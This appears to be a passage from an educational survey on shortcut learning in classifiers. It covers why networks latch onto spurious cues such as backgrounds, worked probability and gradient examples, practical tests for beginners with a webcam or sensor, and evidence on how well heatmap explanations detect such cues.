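When several people are in a room, their reflections overlap, and most systems try to work out who is doing what. These systems have a fixed output for each known person, so they must learn what distinguishes one person's signal from another's. Bayik, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Recognition to Activity Counting*, dropped this requirement by using a classifier that only counts how many people are doing each activity. If two people are walking and one is sitting down, the correct output is 2 for walking, 1 for sitting down and 0 for everything else.

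Bayik and colleagues compared the two approaches on WiMANS, a public dataset of three-second recordings made in three rooms. The recordings cover nine activities and six participants, with up to five present at once. Both classifiers used the same pretrained image network and differed only in their output layer and training goal. The researchers also converted the person-by-person answers into counts so that the results could be compared.

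The table gives the average error in these counts divided by the error from always answering zero. A value of 1 means the classifier is no better than assuming nobody is there. The second column is macro-F1, the F-score averaged over all classes, for the original task of identifying who is doing what.

| Test | Who is doing what, macro-F1 | Count error when derived from those answers | Count error when counting directly |
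|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar people and rooms | 80.0% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| New people | 33.9% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| New room | 38.6% | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The fall to 33.9% with new people is partly due to the task's design. The classifier learned to assign activities to three known people, but the test gave their places in the output to three strangers in an arbitrary order that the classifier could not infer. The derived counts are a fairer measure because swapping two people does not change how many are walking. But their error was barely lower than that of predicting zero every time, while direct counting roughly halved it.

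With familiar people, the derived counts were right for all nine activities in 68.5% of recordings, compared with 57.8% for direct counting. Direct counting did better with new people, at 54.2% compared with 20.7% for the derived counts.

Bayik and colleagues also examined how the two networks represent recordings of one person at a time. They used the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group lie close together and far from other groups. In the network trained to identify both the person and the activity, recordings grouped more strongly by person (0.345) than by activity (0.244). In the counting network, they grouped by activity (0.669) and not by person (−0.037). This is more direct evidence than Varga's that a Wi-Fi classifier can organise its data around identity, although the first network had been trained to tell people apart.

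To check that the difference did not come only from the output layers, the researchers froze both networks and trained the same simple counting layer on top of each. The features from the counting network still gave 26% less error with familiar people and 23% less with new ones. A builder who only needs to know what is happening in a room may therefore get better results by not training the classifier to identify people. The drawback is that care home staff, for example, could tell from a count that someone is lying down, but not which resident it is.

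Counting helped less with a new room, where its error was still two thirds of the error from always answering zero. Bayik and colleagues point out that the room also alters the part of the signal that comes from the activity, and their classifier used signal strengths without subtracting a background. BeamLens did subtract the background and had a much smaller loss, but it also had only one person to recognise, a different set of activities and a fixed arrangement of devices, so the subtraction may not be the reason.

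## Why training settles on the easy cue, and why few examples make it worse

A Wi-Fi signal contains traces of the room, the body and the action, and training determines how much weight the classifier gives each. In many of the cases so far, the intended cue was present in the training data, yet the classifier relied on something else. This happens partly by chance, which matters more in a small dataset, and partly because of how training works.

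### Cues that match the labels by luck

Suppose someone has n independent examples of two classes. Take a yes-or-no property that has nothing to do with the classes, such as whether a door in the background is open, and suppose it is open half the time. The property separates the classes perfectly if it agrees with every label or with none, and the probability of that is

2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n).

For ten examples, this is 1 in 512. But an image has a great many properties. With 1,000 independent ones, the probability that at least one separates ten examples perfectly is

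1 − (1 − 1/512)^1000 ≈ 86%.

With 20 examples, it is only about 0.2%.

The real risk can be higher, because a cue can lower the training error without being perfect. With 20 examples and 1,000 properties, the chance that at least one property sorts 18 or more examples correctly is 33%. A pretrained network also outputs numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so training can adjust the dividing line. An irrelevant number separates five kicks from five punches with probability 2/252, because 2 of the 252 orderings put all of one class first. Among 1,000 independent numbers, at least one is almost certain to separate ten examples, and the chance for 20 examples is about 1%. MobileNet's 1,024 outputs are not independent, so such accidents are less likely than these calculations imply.

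In Geirhos and colleagues' terms, this kind of luck produces overfitting rather than a shortcut. An ordinary held-out test detects it only if the examples are independent.

### Why 200 frames can count as one

Statisticians have a standard formula for samples that resemble each other. If any two of n examples have correlation r, their average is as informative as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

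independent examples. For 200 webcam frames with r = 0.5, the effective number is about 2. With r = 0.95 it is 1.05. Adding frames never raises it above 1/r.

The correlation between frames depends on the property. A moving hand changes position from frame to frame, so 200 frames may contain many different positions. The wall, the lamp and the person's height stay the same throughout a session, so r is 1 and all 200 frames amount to one observation of each.

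Suppose someone films all the kicks in one session and all the punches in another, with 200 frames of each. A property that stays fixed during a session is then observed twice, not 400 times, and the probability that it matches the classes perfectly is 2^(1−2), or one half. Of 1,000 such properties, about 500 would separate the classes perfectly. Spreading each class over five sessions, ten in all, would reduce this to about two. Filming both moves in every session would reduce it to zero, because a property that is the same for both moves in a session cannot distinguish them.

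Frames held out at random from the same two sessions show the same walls and lamps, so all 500 of these cues would also score 100% on the test.

### A model with two cues

Training can rely on a spurious cue even when the intended cue matches the labels better. A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how.

Take 20 examples, half of them kicks and half punches. The intended cue is always right but weak, with a value of +1 for kicks and −1 for punches. The spurious cue is three times as strong, at +3 or −3, but points to the wrong class in two examples, one of each move. Each example also has a quirk of strength 4 that no other example shares, such as a particular fold in a sleeve. The classifier multiplies each of these values by a weight and adds up the results. If m is the total in favour of the correct class, the classifier gives that class the probability

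p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

At each training step, an example changes a cue's weight in proportion to (1 − p) times the cue's value, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. An example the classifier already gets right with high confidence therefore has almost no effect.

All the weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every example. The average push is 0.5 on the intended cue's weight and 3 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5), or 1.2, on the spurious cue's weight. After one step of size 1, p is 99% for the 18 regular examples and 6% for the two exceptions. The push on the intended cue's weight has fallen to 0.10, and nine tenths of it comes from the exceptions, even though the regular examples also contain the intended cue.

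The exceptions continue to weaken the spurious cue and strengthen the intended one, but they also strengthen the weights for their own quirks. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this kind of training eventually approaches the max-margin solution, which separates all the examples with the smallest possible weights. For the 20 examples, scaled so that every total is 1, it looks like this:

| Contribution towards the correct class | 18 regular examples | 2 exceptions |
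|---|---|---|
| Intended cue | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Spurious cue | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| The example's own quirk | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| Total in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total for a new example, without a memorised quirk | 0.82 | −0.14 |

The classifier gets every training example right, but it has memorised the exceptions. It gets all new exceptions wrong, so it scores 90% on new data with the same pairing as the training data and 10% if the pairing is reversed. The rule "corridor means kick" would get the same scores, even though this classifier has learned something about the intended cue.

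With 200 independent examples and 20 exceptions, the same model ends up with a weight of 0.82 on the intended cue and 0.14 on the spurious one, and it gets new exceptions right. Memorising two exceptions requires less weight than relying on the weak intended cue, but memorising 20 requires more. The change comes between 30 and 40 examples here, though that range depends entirely on the strengths chosen for the model. Copying each of the 20 original examples ten times also makes 200, but it doesn't change the final solution. Adding near-identical webcam frames has much the same effect.

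Without the quirks, the spurious cue's share would eventually shrink to nothing. In this model, therefore, the weakened push only delays learning, and memorisation makes the shortcut permanent. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves more generally that if there are few enough exceptions, the max-margin solution must give the spurious cue substantial weight, because fewer exceptions can be fitted with smaller weights.

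### Simplicity, strength and memorisation

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a classifier relies on one cue over another. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks rely on the simplest cue. They measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. A cue that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a cue whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

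They proved that training a network with one hidden layer soon gives the one-cut cue a far larger weight than a three-band cue, even though either would be enough. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later proved a similar bias using a more general definition of a feature.

Larger networks behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car for one class, and a 1 above a truck for the other. All four networks they tried, including a MobileNet, relied only on the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between pictures made no difference, although one of these networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicle photos alone.

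In another experiment, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy with the simple cue and 100% with the seven-band cues. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. They had enough data to learn the seven-band cues, because they reached 100% once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one. These datasets are artificial, and it is a hypothesis that spurious cues in real photos are usually the simple ones. The hypothesis is plausible when the spurious cue is a wall's colour and the intended cue is the position of a leg.

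The second account is about the strength of the cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. (The gradient is the push the examples give the weights.) Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the term precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. One cue starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. This happens in the two-cue model, where raising the spurious cue's strength from 1 to 3 lowers the intended cue's contribution from 0.45 to 0.34.

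Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs between two overlapping cues of unequal strength in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights. They then trained an ordinary network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images whose colour usually matched the label. It scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on a test where the colour was usually wrong, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. Colour was the better cue in training because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them.

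A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the examples contributing to the weight updates for longer, raised the test score to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned the colour, since it scored only 9.4% when colour was the only cue and indicated the wrong class, but it also learned the shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from failing to learn the shapes, not from learning the colour. They used the test set to choose the training settings, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how well the penalty would work elsewhere.

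*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) suggests a third account, in which training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the paper's simulations, both cues are equally easy to learn, but the intended one is noisier. A classifier that uses the intended cue must memorise every example in which the noise misleads it, while one that uses the spurious cue must memorise only the examples where that cue points to the wrong label.

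The accounts differ on whether more data should help. If models keep the shortcut by memorising its exceptions, more independent exceptions should make it too hard to keep. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a large training set did not help, and the networks relied on the simple cue even though it was less reliable. Gradient starvation depends on how strong the cue is and doesn't require memorisation. The accounts are compatible, because a wall behind the kicks could be a simple, strong cue with few exceptions. Experiments on real photos rarely separate these properties.

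A classifier can rely on a spurious cue even when training works as it should. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a linear model that relying on such a cue can reduce the error on new data of the same kind. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates (bigger steps in training) made networks rely less on spurious cues across many datasets. They attribute this to the confident mistakes that networks trained this way make on examples where the cue fails.

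### Whether a larger network makes it worse

Sagawa and colleagues tested the memorisation account by training networks of increasing size to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. They gave each combination of hair colour (the class) and gender (the spurious cue) equal total weight during training, so that the exceptions counted for more. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. The large networks, which fitted every training photo, had a lower average error, but their error on the worst group exceeded 60%.

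In the simulations, making the model larger no longer did harm when the exceptions were as common as the regular examples. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that a large enough linear model can have an error of at least two thirds on its worst group when a model that cannot memorise has a worst-group error below one quarter. The proof requires at least 100 exceptions, outnumbered by 2,000 to 1, and therefore more than 200,000 examples. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but does not directly apply to a set of 40 clips.

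*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger networks generally did not do worse on their worst group, and that larger pretrained ones did better on Waterbirds, a set of bird images pasted onto land and water scenes. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' result for larger networks, because the 2021 paper used ordinary training, which gives the exceptions no extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave poor results on the worst group at every size. A beginner who uses ordinary training therefore has little reason to choose a smaller network to improve worst-group results.

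### One example, five examples and rare classes

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tested classifiers that learn a new sound from one or five recordings. The recordings mixed a main sound, such as coughing, with a quieter background, such as a siren. In one test, each class kept its usual backgrounds, while in the other, the backgrounds changed and also occurred with other classes.

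| Classifier | Examples per class | Usual backgrounds | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, new output layer | 1 | 60.1% | 53.4% |
| Small network, new output layer | 5 | 75.8% | 63.1% |
| Small network, class averages | 1 | 52.1% | 49.8% |
| Small network, class averages | 5 | 71.9% | 61.2% |
| CLAP, a large pretrained audio network, class averages | 5 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, a larger one, class averages | 5 | 94.7% | 85.0% |

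Five examples gave better results than one in both tests, but the improvement was smaller when the backgrounds changed, so the gap between the tests grew for most methods. This is partly because a classifier that does poorly with one example has less accuracy to lose. Abu Ayoub and colleagues write that every method has a gap at every number of examples, but three methods did very slightly better with changed backgrounds when given one example.

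Accuracy also fell when the researchers removed the background from the test recordings, though less than when they changed it. Unfamiliar noise was therefore not the only cause of the drop, and the classifiers had evidently been using the backgrounds.

Class averages show how a classifier can pick up a spurious cue with very little learning. The classifier averages the pretrained network's outputs for the five recordings of each class, then assigns a new recording to the class with the nearest average. Because the network is frozen, neither gradient starvation nor memorisation of exceptions can occur. Averaging five recordings reduces the random variation between coughs by a factor of √5, but a siren present in all five remains at full strength. Adding more examples that share a spurious cue can therefore make the cue clearer.

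The loss depended heavily on the method of comparison. One method that also uses similarities among the unlabelled test recordings lost only 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points with four large pretrained networks. Some other methods lost more than ten.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied datasets in which some classes have many photos and others very few. They trained one network on a balanced collection of 100 classes and another on the same collection with many photos removed. For the same pictures, the two networks produced similar heatmaps for common classes but much less similar ones for rare classes. Wan and colleagues think this happens because a rare class's few photos have similar backgrounds, such as open sea behind every speedboat.

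Reliance on the background is a reasonable explanation for the different heatmaps of rare classes, but the network may instead have learned those classes badly. On one large photo collection, training networks from scratch to produce heatmaps for rare classes that were more like those for common classes raised accuracy on the rare classes by 1.4 to 3.8 points. This supports the background explanation but does not prove it.

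### When a network drops a shortcut

In the two-cue model, a classifier that cannot memorise eventually abandons the spurious cue. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a theory of how long this takes in real networks. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If the shortcut needs larger weights than the intended solution, the shrinkage should gradually push the network away from it. The predicted delay is proportional to

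(1 / (η × λ)) × log(V_shortcut / V_intended),

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and V the sum of the squared weights. With too little decay the shortcut should persist, and with too much the network should learn nothing well.

Truong and Truong tested this by adding coloured borders to small photos of ten kinds of object. Each class had its own border colour, which appeared on a set share of its training photos. The test photos had no borders.

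| Training photos with the matching colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

When the easy cue matched the label in every training example, the network did no better than guessing. If the cue matches in 95% of examples, a collection of 50,000 photos still contains 2,500 exceptions, whereas a set of 40 clips would contain two.

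The evidence for the theory is mixed. In a larger network, moderate weight decay gave the best accuracy, as predicted. In the small network, weak decay did at least as well, and the delay did not follow the formula. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group stayed between 7 and 9% regardless of the decay. The theory assumes that shortcuts need larger weights, but Truong and Truong also justify one of its steps by saying that shortcuts need smaller ones. In Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, the shortcut needs smaller weights when exceptions are rare, so weight decay would favour it.

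Changing what the network learns may be more effective. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell the classes apart, so it can stop improving once one cue does that. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like as a whole, and chooses the class that makes a new input most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds from scratch on Waterbirds. The generative classifier scored 79.4% on its worst group, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary one, and enlarging the ordinary network did not help.

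They also measured the gradients while training classifiers to detect toxic language in online comments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from the regular examples quickly vanished, and the gradient from the exceptions faded later. In the generative classifier, neither faded. This is direct evidence that the process in the two-cue model also occurs in a real network. The generative classifier had higher accuracy on its worst group of comments (61.4% compared with 53.3%) but lower accuracy overall (79.8% compared with 90.6%).

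Li and colleagues also examined a simple model with an intended cue, a spurious cue that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise values. Ordinary logistic regression gave the spurious cue considerable weight until it had thousands of examples, while a simple generative method gave it almost none with as few as 16 examples. But when they made the intended cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

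### When only a small layer learns

Most of these experiments trained whole networks, whereas a beginner's tool trains a small layer on top of a frozen network. That layer can still memorise its training examples. Even a single output layer that receives 1,024 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 examples, unless their values happen to line up in some special way. Forty clips or 200 pictures are well within that limit.

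Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment comes close to this situation. They froze a pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained one layer on them. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Layers large enough to fit every training photo had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. The experiment also gave the exceptions extra weight, which Teachable Machine does not do.

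Pezeshki and colleagues' simplified network describes a single layer on frozen features well, because the output of such a layer is a linear function of its weights. It fits Teachable Machine less exactly, since that tool's image classifier has a second small layer. The max-margin result also describes where very long training leads, but a beginner's classifier trains for seconds. Its training may stop while the spurious cue is still dominant, as happened in the original Waterbirds study when a ResNet-50 stopped training after one pass through the photos.

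Simplicity bias is harder to apply here, because the frozen network determines which cues are simple. MobileNet was trained to classify objects, so a linear boundary in its output may separate cups from books as easily as it separates two backgrounds. Kicks and punches were not among its classes, and a linear boundary may separate them much less cleanly. Training on objects may be one reason pretraining helps on Waterbirds, where the intended cue is a kind of object. In the two recent studies, ordinary classifiers trained from scratch scored between 7 and 32% on the worst group. The original study's pretrained ResNet-50 reached 60.0% after full training, although the networks and settings differed in other ways too.

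A small layer also cannot recover information that the frozen network has discarded. If the 1,024 numbers differ clearly between a corridor and a classroom but barely between a raised leg and a raised arm, the background is the best cue available. Adding kicks filmed in the classroom would then lower the score without teaching the classifier to recognise a kick.

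## Simple tests that reveal a spurious cue, and what each can show

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score as well on a random split as one that learned the intended rule. To tell which it learned, a builder needs test conditions where the two give different answers. The simplest way to create them is to change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a famous early example. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts had apparently confirmed it. A researcher named Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer; the horse had been reading the questioner's posture.

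### A procedure for one person with a webcam or a sensor

The first step is to list whatever differs between the classes in the training examples, such as the wall, the lamp, the distance, the performer or which way up the sensor was. The tester then recreates the training set-up and performs each action ten times as a baseline. If possible, a friend notes the classifier's answers while the performer looks away from the screen. Anyone who watches the live confidence score will tend to adjust a movement, such as a kick, until the classifier recognises it, much as Clever Hans's questioners helped the horse without meaning to.

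Four tests follow:

1. Keep the action and change one thing. Hang a sheet over the wall, switch on another lamp, step back a metre, ask a friend to stand in view, or let a taller or shorter person perform. Test every class, and restore the original set-up before the next change.
2. Keep the scene and remove the action. Point the camera at the empty corridor, then at the empty classroom. With a sensor, hold still in the starting position of each movement.
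3. Swap the scenes of two classes. Kick where the punches took place in training, and punch where the kicks did.
4. Test in a new session. On another day, set up the camera or put on the sensor again and repeat the baseline.

| Test | Points to a shortcut | Points to a coverage gap | Points to an upstream failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | Errors favour the class that went with the new condition in training | Errors have no link with the training pairings | Errors occur only when the skeleton or the readings are wrong |
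| Action removed | Each empty scene gets the class filmed there | Every empty scene gets the same answer, or the answer wavers | A skeleton appears on the furniture |
| Scenes swapped | Score far below chance | Score lower, but not far below chance | Errors follow bad skeletons in both scenes |
| New session | Errors favour the class whose training conditions the new session resembles | Errors spread over the classes | The same pose gives different joints or readings |

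The direction of the errors is the most useful clue, but it can mislead. A classifier may give the same answer to all unfamiliar input, and that answer may happen to be the class the tester suspected. To check for this, the tester can remove the suspected cue from examples of the class that had it and see whether errors appear there too.

Removing the action gives only weak evidence by itself, because the classifier has to name some class, as it did for the bare tablecloth. Different answers for two empty scenes are better evidence, but the classifier may rely on the scene only when nobody is in it. Swapping the scenes puts the action and the scene in conflict. Researchers do this on a larger scale when they paste thousands of objects onto new backgrounds. With two classes and ten tries of each, random guessing gets five or fewer of the 20 right only 2% of the time.

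Changing one thing in a test often changes others too. Stepping back makes the body smaller and shows more of the wall. A friend in view covers part of the wall and may cast a shadow, so a useful check is to put a coat stand in the same place. If the coat stand causes the same errors, the classifier is not reacting specifically to a person. A new session changes even more, so a failure there does not identify the cue. Of the four tests, though, a good result in a new session is the best sign that the classifier will work tomorrow.

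### How many tries without a failure are enough

If a classifier fails with probability p on each try, the chance that n independent tries show no failure is

(1 − p)^n.

For a classifier that fails 20% of the time, ten tries show no failure with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 10 tries | Chance of no failure in 30 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
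|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5 |

A tester who has seen no failure can also work out how high the failure rate might still be. At 95% confidence, the limit is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier makes no errors in 10 tries, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 tries, the limit falls to about 10%. These limits apply only to the conditions tested, so 30 correctly classified kicks in front of one wall don't show how often the classifier would fail in front of another.

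Ordinary test sets often contain very few examples in which the spurious cue points to the wrong class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) deliberately used small, strongly biased datasets. In most of them, each of the smallest groups, where the cue pointed to the wrong class, had only two of the 200 images used to check the model. A model that gets half of such a group wrong would still get both images right a quarter of the time.

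### Comparing tries before and after a change

Some kicks are harder to recognise than others whatever the wall looks like. A paired comparison allows for this. The tester performs the same kind of kick or punch once in each condition, and a coin decides which condition comes first, so that fading daylight or tired legs do not always affect the same one. Suppose 20 pairs turn out like this:

| | Right with the new wall | Wrong with the new wall |
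|---|---|---|
| Right with the old wall | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong with the old wall | 0 | 6 |

The 14 pairs with the same result in both conditions give no information about which wall is worse. If the wall made no difference, each of the other six would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Comparing 14 and 8 correct out of 20 as if they came from unrelated groups ignores the pairing and gives about 11%. Five disagreements in the same direction would give 6%, so a test with fewer than six disagreements cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

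Testing ten harmless changes at that threshold gives up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10), so a change that seems to matter should be retested with a new set of tries.

The tester can check whether the errors go in the suspected direction with the "spurious score" from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The tester takes inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the suspected class, then adds the cue to them. The score is the share that switch to the suspected class. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as dependent on the cue if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue they tested.

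With a live performance, some answers would switch on a second try anyway, so the score needs a control. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for text classifiers, compares two rates: how often the classifier gives the suspected label when the cue is present but the label is wrong, and how often it gives that label when the cue is absent. Suppose the classifier calls 12 of 20 punches with a bystander "kick", compared with 4 of 20 punches alone. Then

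z = (0.6 − 0.2) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 2.6,

where 0.4 is the overall share of "kick" answers. Chance would produce a z this high only about 0.5% of the time. *UNMASK* applies this screening to training texts, which is risky for small classifiers. One that has memorised its exceptions would get them right in training and seem not to use the cue.

### Why one tall tester says little about tall people

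All these calculations assume independent tries, but repeated tries by one person are not independent. Suppose the basketball glove always fails for 40% of tall people and always works for the rest. A single tall tester has a 60% chance of seeing no failure, whether they make three throws or 300. If five tall people make one throw each, the chance of no failure is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

In practice, one person's tries rarely all succeed or all fail, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between them, 30 tries carry about as much information as two independent ones. Thirty failures by one tall player would show that the glove does not work for that player, but not that height is the reason.

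To test whether a classifier's results depend on height, a tester needs several tall and several short people, with one overall result for each. If the classifier fails for three tall people and works for three short ones, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 20. With five of each, it is 1 in 252. Even then, the cause could be height or something correlated with it. Shuffling labels between people, as researchers do with diagnoses, tests whether the classifier recognizes individuals but does not show which of their properties it uses to do so.

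### Can a heatmap replace these tests?

You can make a heatmap of a single prediction in seconds, without another person or a different background. In the wolf and husky experiment, many more students named the snow as a cue after seeing such explanations. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help people who don't already know what to look for.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photos of dogs, after adding a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. The hand networks classified the stage of bone development, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers used the spurious score to confirm which networks depended on a cue. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly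 a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

For the heatmaps, they calculated how alike two maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Three heatmap methods | Guided Backprop, a fourth method |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the image, network uses it: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
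| Tag in the image, network ignores it: similarity to the same map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also partly marked it when the network did not. On images without the tag, three of the methods gave rather different maps for the network that used the tag and the normal one. A builder usually has only one network, so they can't use this difference as a warning. All the heatmap methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

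Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a model before, and only some participants knew about possible spurious cues.

| Median rating of the cue-dependent model | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
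| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the model. Some of the caution was misplaced, since influential examples lowered the median for a normal model from 4 to 3 among people not told about cues.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's explanations whether it used the cue. With heatmaps, this classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with pictures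 that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class.

This is good evidence that the cue leaves traces in the heatmaps. It does not help a builder much, because the detector learned from many networks with the same planted cue, so someone had to know the cue to build the detector.

### Evidence for and against explanations since 2025

The watermark study by Clark and colleagues directly compares heatmaps with a change of data. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, and in another, half of each did. The network trained on the first set had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The network trained on the second set had an AUC of 0.89 on both. The heatmaps hardly distinguished the two networks. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation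 in the importance the heatmaps gave to the watermark area.

Clark and colleagues found much the same with lightness. In one training set, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. The resulting network's AUC fell from 0.97 on similar pictures to 0.64 when dark and light pictures were equally common in both classes. Its heatmaps again depended mainly on each picture's brightness. They tested one type of network and left the methods at their default settings, so other networks or settings may do better.

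Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that heatmaps also did little to identify individual mistakes. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, California and Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions for each network. They then tried to detect errors using the network's confidence, with and without a measure of how closely the heatmap focused on the chest. When they calibrated the detector at the first hospital, adding the heatmap measure never improved AUC by more than 0.011. This measure could miss some shortcuts, because a spurious cue such as a medical tube can lie inside the chest.

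A misleading explanation may be worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study with 1,150 participants in which people who saw explanation maps unrelated to how the classifier worked became worse at predicting its outputs.

The favourable results mostly come from planted cues or from combining many explanations. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), explanations located a planted cough that an emotion classifier relied on, with an average AUC of 0.92. But in the example shown, the explanation for a normal classifier also gave the cough some importance. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recur across explanations and found a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. A person still had to listen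 to these sounds and judge whether they made sense. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that averaging heatmaps over parts of the image, such as the sky or a face, can find shortcuts that occur in only a few pictures.

Delzer and Bender explain that a few individual heatmaps cannot rule out a spurious cue, because the chosen pictures may not contain it. They used SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps from a whole dataset, to find the rules a network had learned. It worked poorly on complex cues, such as a person's gender, and on very rare exceptions. Heatmaps also have trouble with cues that have no location of their own. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that heatmaps can miss sensitivity to geometric changes. If a classifier tells kicks from punches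 by how large the person appears, a heatmap that highlights the person will look reasonable.

A heatmap is therefore most useful for suggesting what to change next. If it highlights the door, the builder can open the door and kick again. To confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the explanation on an input that contains the cue, for the class associated with that cue.

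### What casual testing misses

Testers cannot vary a cue they haven't thought of. Hong and colleagues' beginners rarely changed the light, and specialists overlook cues too. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) sorted the pictures in each class by how strongly they activated certain features inside a network. People then reviewed 5,000 pairs of class and feature in ImageNet and judged 630 to be spurious. The spurious features included human hands and rippling water. In celebrity photos used to study gender as a spurious cue for hair colour, the same method also revealed skin colour as a cue. A beginner can do something similar by viewing all the pictures of one class on one screen and looking for what they share.

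Some cues may be invisible to people, so no tester would think of varying them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that networks could classify small photos as accurately from a selected 5% of the pixels as from the whole picture. These scattered pixels looked meaningless to people. The selection may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose the pixels that kept each network confident, and other networks correctly classified only 26 to 29% of one network's selections.

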